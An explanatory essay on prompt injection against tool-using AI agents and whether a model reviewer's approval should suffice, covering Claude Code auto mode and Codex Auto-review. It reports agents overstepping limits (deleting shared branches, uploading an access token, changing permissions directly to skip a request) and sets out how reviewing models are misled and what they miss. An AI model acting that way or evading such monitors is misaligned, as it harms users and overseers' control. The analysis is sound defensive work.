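# Why an AI model's verdict should not be the only authorization for agent actions exposed to prompt injection

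## Agents, planted instructions and the granting of permission

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a command shell, a web browser, an email account or a payment service. As it works, it reads a lot of text that neither its user nor the company running it wrote. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions where the agent will read them and gets the model to follow them.

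Developers commonly require approval before an agent can use its more dangerous tools. In the familiar version, a person presses a button to approve the action. Since 2026, a second language model has often made the decision instead, as in the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code and the Auto-review feature of OpenAI's Codex. The dispute is over whether the second model's verdict should be enough by itself, given that an attacker's text may have produced the request.

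### How an agent acts

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a safer design for coding agents, describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, and a harness, which is the ordinary program that runs the loop. The harness gives the model its context, which is the whole transcript so far: the operator's instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned. The model then outputs a proposal, which names a tool and gives the concrete arguments to call it with. A proposal is only text in an agreed format, so the model cannot move a file or transfer money by itself. The harness executes the call and appends the result to the context, and the model produces its next proposal from the longer transcript.

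The harness performs every effect, so it is the obvious place for a check. The danger comes from the growing transcript. An email that the agent opened at step two is still in the context at step nine, next to the user's request.

The texts in that transcript do not deserve equal trust. In a coding session, *Authority Is Not a String* counts the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted, and file contents, command output and any settings file that a project contributor can edit as untrusted. For other agents too, untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than the user or operator could have written. Most of it is harmless, and calling it untrusted means only that someone else had the opportunity to plant instructions in it.

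### Why a model cannot simply ignore planted instructions

Older software has also had trouble with data being run as commands. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Programmers can solve this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

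Language models have no such cure, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre published the piece in December 2025, and it is a fair guide to the current official view. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email are all parts of that sequence. Developers can mark some parts as data, or train the model to give others priority. Both lower the odds of a successful attack, but the underlying technology has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. More training does not always help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the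 same prompt injection*, reported a case in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early discussion was mostly about users typing hostile text into a chatbot, in effect attacking their own sessions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the case that matters for agents, in which an attacker with no access to the system leaves text where an application will retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications, and they classified the routes by which planted text arrives, such as web pages found by a search and emails sent to an assistant that reads the inbox. They also observed that when a model is connected to tools, having it process retrieved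 text resembles running arbitrary code. That comparison has lasted better than the systems they attacked, which are long out of date.

The attack has since been found outside research settings. Ox Security, a security vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Of the components the company had flagged as suspicious, 22% of servers offering tools to agents and 26% of "skills", which are packaged instructions for agents, contained prompt injection or a related attack called tool poisoning. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how common the problem is overall.

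### The October invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's October invoice. The invoice arrives in an email where an attacker has planted text giving a different bank account. The agent reads the email and proposes a transfer with the correct supplier name and amount but the wrong account. Who should authorize the transfer, and what would they need to know?

The proposed payment looks ordinary. The user asked for a payment and named no account, presumably because they expected the agent to read it off the invoice, and suppliers do sometimes change banks. If the planted text had made the agent forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, an approver could at least notice that nobody had asked for that. Here the agent proposes the task the user set, with one value, the account, changed. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor that sits outside the agent's reach, lists inserting untrusted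 values into trusted arguments among the attacker's goals, along with data theft, changes that no trusted person requested, and persistence into later sessions.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes that information an agent finds while working may fill in the details of an authority the user has already given, but may not create a new one. This principle doesn't clearly settle the invoice case, because "Pay the October invoice" could authorise a payment to whatever account the email names, or only to an account that the supplier really holds. Nearly every user would mean the latter, but few if any would think to say so.

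Before approving this payment, an approver needs to know that the user asked for it, how much the supplier is owed, and which account belongs to the supplier. The user's request settles the first point, and a purchase order may settle the amount. The account details have to come from a source the email's author could not alter, such as a supplier register, the record of past payments, or a call to a phone number already on file. An approver who has only the email and the proposal cannot know which account is the supplier's, however intelligent that approver is.

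A rule written in code can still check the wrong things. An opinion article published by O'Reilly argues for such rules and gives a sample rule for approving invoices. The sample tests the vendor and the amount but has no field for a bank account. The October transfer would pass both tests because its vendor and amount are correct. Checking the account against a register doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing authorisation rules, acknowledges that a compromised directory can return the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its rule. Someone must eventually decide to trust a new account number from then on (security researchers call this decision endorsement), and an attacker would want to influence that decision.

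### Proposing, judging and granting

Proposing, judging and granting an action are easy to confuse. The agent *proposes* a specific action. Someone or something may *judge* whether it is safe and fits the task. Someone or something also *grants* it, which means making the decision that lets it run. People tend not to separate judging from granting, probably because the two can happen together, as when a bookkeeper reads a payment slip, finds it in order and signs it.

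In software, judging an action and granting permission for it can happen separately. A model can rate a transfer as suspicious and send the rating to a log that nobody consults before the money leaves, so its judgment has no effect on whether the transfer goes through. A bank's system can also allow every transfer to a registered account below some limit without anyone judging the particular payment. Once a developer wires the harness to run whatever a second model labels as allowed, that model's judgment becomes the grant of permission. A model in this position is a model approver.

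Many agents do not even separate proposing an action from granting permission for it. *AgentCap* (2026) points out that an agent often works with credentials that remain valid for a whole session, so an injected instruction can be carried out without any authorisation check. This can go wrong even without an attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, described a test of an office assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. Vuppala argues that a valid sign-in shows who is asking and the request shows what they want, but neither settles what the agent may do. He adds that a record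 of approval means nothing if the agent can press its own approve button.

Granting permission deserves most of the attention because harm begins there. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* places the security failure at the moment an unauthorised call reaches the real tool, rather than earlier, when hostile text sways the model. If an agent accepts the planted account number and its call is then refused, the user loses some time but no money.

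### What older computer security already worked out

Programs that act for one party on another party's input are an old problem. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own standing permission, and no way to keep them apart. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges steers it into using them.

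The agent with the invoice is such a deputy. It has the user's authority to pay, but it got the account number from a stranger. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so that naming a file is never enough to gain access. The equivalent for the invoice would be a token standing for the supplier's account on file, instead of an account number copied from an email. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy and doubts that anyone can fix this. He advises developers to use safeguards that are not language models to limit what it can do.

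The cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on agents in May 2026. Haunted Lighthouse (2026) describes a scenario from the guidance in which an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent, inherits the agent's excessive privileges and gets payments approved, while the audit logs look legitimate. In the passage TinyFish quotes, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

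The standard account of where a permission check belongs comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. It describes a reference monitor, a component that checks every access a program attempts against a list of what is allowed. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson and his panel found that one commercial operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to meet the last requirement. A language model with billions of numerical weights is much further from meeting it, so a model that approves agent actions is not a reference monitor in Anderson's sense.

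*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes two further principles that apply to agents. Complete mediation requires a check on every access. In the invoice example, the check must also cover a payment that the agent makes through a script instead of the payment tool. Least privilege requires that a program hold only the permissions its task needs, so the agent should be able to make one payment to one supplier, without unrestricted access to the company's bank account.

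Least privilege gives only limited protection in the invoice case, because permission for "one payment to one supplier" doesn't specify the account number. David C passes on a stricter version, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes text from some party has its privileges reduced to those of that party. An agent that had opened the supplier's email could then make no payments at all, which would prevent the theft but also leave the October invoice unpaid.

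These ideas leave open who should decide which actions an agent may take. A reference monitor enforces a list of rules that somebody else wrote, and as *Agenra* concedes, it cannot enforce a rule missing from that list.

### The claim in dispute, and four views of it

When an attacker may have shaped a proposed action, a language model's verdict should not be the only authorization for it. This thesis does not apply to proposals that no untrusted content could have influenced. Model review is still useful, because a model can stop a bad transfer or flag it for a person without having sole authority to approve transfers.

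People who build and study these systems hold four broad views.

- A second model can approve actions, because it can weigh context that rules miss and does not tire or slow the work down as a person would.
- A person should approve actions, because the user knows what they meant by the request and has to live with the result.
- Fixed rules should approve actions, because ordinary code gives the same answer whatever the surrounding text says, sometimes with the help of integrity labels that record whether an untrusted source could have influenced a piece of data.
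- A model may refuse an action or pass it upward but may not grant it alone, so that the final yes always depends on a rule or a person.

Actual designs do not always fit just one of these views. *ToolFence* (2026) turns the user's request into a set of permissions that ordinary code enforces, which resembles the view that favours fixed rules. But when a legitimate next step falls outside those permissions, the system calls a model that can grant a new one, which the code then honours for later calls. Rules govern most actions, but a model can still authorize some that the rules don't cover. The October transfer could well go to the model for approval, since the request never mentioned an account.

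## The view that a second model can approve actions

Anthropic and OpenAI claim that the models approving actions in Claude Code and Codex do better than users who are asked for permission all day, but they don't claim that the models are infallible.

### Why the companies moved away from prompts

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's design post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Still, Anthropic thinks people stop paying attention to what they approve when they have to click "approve" this often.

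To avoid clicking through prompts, they can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. But someone has to configure every new capability, and tasks that need the network break the isolation. They can also switch off the prompts, which is easy but leaves no protection.

OpenAI found the same habits among users of Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that friction itself harms security. Frustrated users move to Full Access mode, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything. Others write rules that permit whole families of commands, such as everything beginning with "python", or approve commands that they don't understand. Work is also lost, since an agent can't run in the background for hours if it has to wait for a click every few minutes.

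The merits of a model approver therefore depend a good deal on what it replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who has switched all prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully before approving it. The company expects few people to be in the second group, and its later study supports that view: the 1,053 paid testers let most dangerous commands through. But these comparisons are with a tired person or no check at all, so they don't show that the model's approval should be sufficient where a rule or a second signature could also be required.

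### Reading intent, and having only one job

Whether a command is acceptable often depends on what the user asked for, which can't be determined from the command alone. In one example from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The same command would have been fine if the user had named the shared branches.

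In another case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The reviewing model blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. A fixed rule forbidding that role to everyone would also stop an administrator who intended to assign it.

A model can also judge actions that an agent carries out indirectly. If an agent writes commands to a file and then runs the file, a rule that looks at the first words of the command has little information about what the file would do. Anthropic instructs its reviewing model to judge the file's effects. Trębacz and colleagues write that, compared with traditional security systems, their reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

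They also argue that the agent and the reviewer should have separate roles. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a permission boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Keeping that decision in a separate model call also lets engineers test and improve the approval policy by itself. This seems right, but a reviewer under no pressure to finish the task can still misjudge what the user wanted, and hostile text among its inputs can still sway it.

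Both companies were concerned about more than attackers. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager and does more than the user would allow, it misjudges how far the effects reach, planted text has hijacked it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see the last of these in practice. It tuned its reviewing model to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because internal testing had produced examples of both. In one example, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

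Anthropic argues that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. That is true, but some cases are harder to recognise than others. An attacker has good reason to choose actions that will look acceptable to a reviewer, which an overeager agent doesn't usually do.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts proposals into three tiers, and only the third involves the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the transcript classifier.

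1. Tools on a built-in list that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run at once. So do commands that the user has specifically allowed. Claude Code sets aside the user's broadest rules while auto mode is on, because a rule that allows any shell command would keep the most dangerous proposals away from the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review by the model, since the user can inspect them later through version control.
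3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

Ordinary code thus grants most actions, and the model grants the ones with a serious downside.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it produces a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Anthropic chose this design to limit cost, since the slower reasoning runs only when the first stage blocks an action. At launch the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation lists Sonnet 5 as the default.

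The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results that the tools returned. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent's explanations can't influence the verdict, and the tool results because they are where hostile text arrives. Since March, Anthropic has added CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a summary of what would be lost. Newer versions of Claude Code can also have Anthropic's server review actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests. The documentation's statement that tool results are stripped out refers to the requests that Claude Code itself sends.

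A fixed template tells the classifier how to work out what an action would really do and what counts as permission. By default it treats as trusted only the project's own folder and the repositories linked to it. More than twenty rules cover things to block, such as sending internal data outside, disabling logs, running code from unknown sources and deploying to production. In its configuration guide Anthropic sets out the order in which these apply:

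- "Hard" denials hold whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending data to outsiders.
- "Soft" denials cover destructive actions, and listed exceptions can lift them.
- A user's message can also lift a soft denial if it directly and specifically describes the action.

"Clean up the repo" therefore doesn't permit a force-push, which overwrites a shared branch's history, but "force-push this branch" does.

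Even the hard denials depend on a model's judgment. Administrators write them as prose, and the classifier decides whether a given upload falls under the prohibition. For actions that must never run, Anthropic directs administrators to a different setting, which Claude Code enforces before it consults the classifier.

A separate probe scans each tool result before it enters the agent's context. If the text looks like a hijacking attempt, the probe adds a warning but leaves the text in place. An attacker therefore has to evade the probe or succeed despite its warning, and then get the agent to propose an action that the classifier approves as both safe and in line with the user's wishes. Anthropic considers this significantly harder than defeating either layer alone.

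Delegating work to a subagent needs its own checks, because the subagent receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so every task looks as if the user had ordered it. Claude Code therefore has the classifier review the task before the handover, while it can still distinguish the agent's choice from the user's request. The classifier reviews the subagent's work again at the end, but a bad verdict at that point only adds a warning to the report.

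When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues, and Claude receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At launch, an unattended run ended at that point. According to the current documentation, Claude now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This helps when the classifier was wrong, but it also removes the fixed limit on how many attempts planted text can cause in an unattended run.

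In the October invoice example, the classifier would receive "Pay the October invoice" and a bank transfer call containing a name, an amount and an account number, but not the email. Anthropic's own examples suggest that the classifier should block the transfer. In one of them, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block that cancellation because the user never identified the job. The user never identified the account for the invoice either, but the classifier would have the same reason to block the transfer if the account number were genuine, since nothing in its input distinguishes the supplier's account from the attacker's.

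### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and published the results for the quick filter alone and for both stages together.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls by employees) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

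The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, which makes the product usable. It also lets through roughly one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic could have had a miss rate of 6.6% on overeager actions by interrupting harmless work about twenty times as often.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because the 52 actions came from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out those that nobody noticed.

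In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but accepted a sign of consent that did not cover it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the code), the classifier took this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated a user's earlier approval of one action as standing approval for similar ones. Anthropic says the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" but doesn't check whether the consent extends to everything the action would affect. Its engineers tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but every change they tried did more harm than good.

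The October transfer could lead to the same mistake because it also includes a real sign of consent. Anthropic's current documentation requires more specific wording than users might expect. "You can force-push" authorizes nothing unless the user also names the branch, and a permission normally covers one action. These rules are a sensible response to the March problem, but the classifier still has to apply them correctly.

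None of the three sets included a complete injection attack, in which planted text hijacks the agent and the classifier then judges the action the agent proposes. The synthetic set comes closest, since it contains the kind of action an attacker would want, often obfuscated. Anthropic later commissioned tests from Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs that did involve attackers.

The company also studied real use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least production-level severity, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%, and it was lower at every level of severity. The difference is suggestive,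 but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in the work they did or the care they took. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they do not directly measure how often harm occurs in all sessions.

### How Codex Auto-review decides

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, relies more on the sandbox. Inside the sandbox, Codex can read files, edit within an agreed folder and run local commands without a model's review. A model reviews an action only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary, for example to reach a blocked network address, write to a file elsewhere or open a new website. *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, explains that the model replaces the person who would otherwise review these requests and that the permissions stay the same.

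Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval all 720 would have interrupted someone, and from this comparison OpenAI estimates that sessions stop about 200 times less often with the reviewer.

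The reviewer is a Codex agent, which in April ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. It receives the exact action awaiting approval and a condensed transcript of the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs. OpenAI withholds only the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only lookups, though it seldom does.

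Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, Codex's can receive the content that the agent has read, which in the invoice case could include the supplier's email. The reviewer might then detect something odd about the new account, but it would also be exposed to the attacker's text.

The main agent receives each refusal with reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by indirect means. Codex ends the current turn after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A user who disagrees can approve one refused action for one retry. The reviewer then checks the request again, with the user's approval attached, and may still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

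### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's evaluations measure usability and safety separately. To measure usability, or how rarely Auto-review gets in the way, Trębacz and colleagues took requests that users had approved in real internal sessions from March 2026 and found that Auto-review also approved 99.1% of them. This figure is not evidence of safety because, as Trębacz and colleagues say, users approve commands without fully understanding them.

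The safety evaluation used mostly synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Its metric is recall, the share of harmful actions caught, which is 100% minus the miss rate.

- On overeager actions, such as unintended transfers of data and irreversible operations, recall was 90.3%.
- On prompt injections it was 99.3%, for attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data to an outside address.
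- On the hard part of a test called MonitoringBench it was 96.1%. Here the reviewer succeeded if it would have rejected any of the actions in a sequence.

The 99.3% covers only the attack categories just named. Recall on injections falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, according to a footnote. OpenAI says the reviewer let most of the additional cases through because they weren't serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. This may well be true, since Auto-review is designed to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, and an injected instruction in a test case can have a trivial effect. But the explanation depends on OpenAI's own judgement of seriousness, and the company gives neither the number of cases nor a breakdown of the misses. For a reader concerned about altered data, such as a changed account number, 90.2% is more relevant than 99.3%.

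These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two products. Anthropic measured its 17% on real actions, while OpenAI measured its 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions on synthetic ones, and each company built its own test set. The reviewers also receive different proposed actions, because Codex's sandbox handles much of what Claude Code sends to its classifier.

### From an option to the default

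Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview that developers had to switch on. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that it became the default for individual and team subscribers on August 14. It stayed optional for business customers on the Enterprise plan and those who use Claude through cloud providers, so that their administrators could assess it first. By November, the documentation listed auto mode as the built-in default on every plan and provider for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, except for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for health data.

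On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. As the company points out, the published measurements all concern Claude Code. Coding is easier for a reviewing model because version control preserves earlier states and a command specifies what it will do. An assistant that handles correspondence or purchases has fewer of these aids, so the error rates from Claude Code may not carry over.

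OpenAI has been more reserved about making the reviewer the default. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an August release that lets users hand approvals to the reviewer with a single command-line option. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, still recommended asking the user for most tasks, and users of the desktop app had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could select it. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists changes to the reviewer into mid-November, along with newly documented rules that can require fresh approval from a person for particular commands.

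### Limits that the companies state themselves

Anthropic's reservations about auto mode have changed little since launch. In March, Techzine's *Claude Code gets auto mode to reduce interruptions* reported that Anthropic still advised using it in isolated environments and warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear or when it had too little information about the environment. In its August announcement, Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

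That last piece of advice is hard to follow when the default no longer asks for approval, because a user can review a production change only if something stops it first. The classifier blocks production deployments unless the user has authorised them, and users can write a rule that always prompts for a given command. But the block depends on the model identifying the change correctly, and the rule only helps if the user anticipated the command.

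Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI disclose that human and automated red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses) found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. They say they are fixing these, but they do not expect this class of system ever to provide deterministic guarantees. They also do not offer it as protection against an agent that hides its intentions, since such an agent could submit a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed. The product documentation adds that mistakes are especially likely in adversarial or unusual contexts.

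OpenAI doesn't rely on Auto-review alone when its own employees use Codex. Its account of this internal use (OpenAI, 2026) describes a sandbox that employees cannot switch off, a network policy that blocks some destinations, rules for specific commands and detailed logs for the security team. Within those limits, Auto-review may approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if it finds that the user has sufficiently authorised them.

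Those outer limits work well against actions that a company never wants, such as uploads to a public text-sharing site. They are much less effective against the October transfer, because this company does want its agent to pay suppliers. Unless a rule requires a person to approve payments, the transfer would need only the model's approval.

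## The view that a person should approve actions

The best argument for human approval is that a person can know things that no attacker had a chance to tamper with. The October invoice is a good example. The company's bookkeeper may remember paying this supplier into the same account for six years. That memory was never part of the agent's context, so nothing planted in an email can alter it.

The bookkeeper can also check by phoning the supplier on the number already on file. An attacker who can write an email usually doesn't control the supplier's phone. An agent with a phone tool could make the same call, but someone has to make sure it doesn't take the number from the email.

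Companies can also hold a person accountable. TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* says the hard problem in agent security is accountability, meaning whether a company can prove that a specific person approved a high-consequence action. The author is a product manager at Yubico, which sells hardware keys that provide such proof, but the argument doesn't depend on the product. A bookkeeper who will have to explain a lost payment has a reason to call and verify the request, while a model faces no such consequences. However, if the bookkeeper has clicked through three hundred requests that day, their approval mostly shows who is responsible and is weak evidence that they checked the payment.

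These advantages help only if the person uses them. Someone who clicks "approve" after glancing at the supplier's name and the amount hasn't used any private knowledge.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

The largest test of how people handle permission prompts comes from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about auto mode. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

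The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

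Willison pointed out on his weblog that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. People caught 6 of those 116 commands, about 5%, compared with almost 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. They therefore did worse where their review was most needed, perhaps because the commands auto mode missed were also harder for a person to recognise. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one confusing command could account for much of this pattern.

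If either the tester or the model could have refused a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. That is a small gain for having a person answer every prompt, and it depends on people checking just as carefully after learning that a model had already checked.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Tiredness within the session can explain only part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts without checking them from their ordinary work.

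These percentages may not describe how people behave outside the study. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have cared mainly about finishing. Anthropic ran the comparison and sells the product that came out ahead. The commands were also obviously dangerous, and the study doesn't describe them as designed to fool the model, as an attacker's would be. These weaknesses alone probably don't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but the 89% should not be read as auto mode's success rate against a planned attack. Neither figure is much help in judging the October transfer, which doesn't look dangerous.

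### What other researchers have found

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. Agent developers still rely heavily on approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that 15 of 21 production systems ask for approval while the agent works, and rates this as the most mentally demanding kind of control. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that they tended towards two extremes, either prompting users frequently or leaving the decision to a model whose workings users could barely see or adjust.

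Software practitioners describe the fatigue themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and then ran a survey in which 107 answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third admitted they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

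About three quarters of the same respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. These habits are sensible, but looking harder at unexpected requests would help little with the invoice, because the user is expecting a payment request.

Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic's usage data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had either done this or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed all actions without prompting. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the user saw a prompt that showed a command without explaining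 what it would do to the files.

People also miss problems when nobody is rushing them through prompts. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants carried out everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. With only a static notice about possible risks, 8.6% noticed anything odd. An alert that interrupted the work raised this to 25.0%. These percentages measure how many people noticed a problem, not how many approved an action. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible error.

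Fatigue is harder to separate from justified trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studies people reviewing code written by agents and finds that they wrote 28% fewer comments as they approved more of it. That looks like declining effort, although the paper cannot fully rule out that reviewers had good reason to relax. Anthropic's planted commands are more informative because the right answer was known.

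*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for human approval. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

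This is more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, all in plain language that named the data, recipient or amount involved. None of the seven actions came from an attacker, and some were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which most people were happy for the agent to do. The study suggests that people can exercise judgment when requests are few and readable, but they still approved about 40% of the actions they had never asked for.

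### Would fewer decisions get more attention?

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise some kinds of request more than others, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that users read them.

But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety. They may dislike the approach or realise that they explained the task badly. They also care about the plan, whereas a permission prompt interrupts their work. The 39% figure therefore suggests that people read plans, but doesn't show how many would notice a dangerous step in one. In the invoice example, the user would approve a reasonable plan, "Read the supplier's email and pay the October invoice", before the agent had opened the email that supplies the wrong account.

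Asking people less often isn't enough by itself either. In a second group in Yan's study, a model let 8 of the 18 actions run and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the task. Participants still approved 46% of those 7. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They mostly chose "ask", answered about 11 prompts on average, and blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions.

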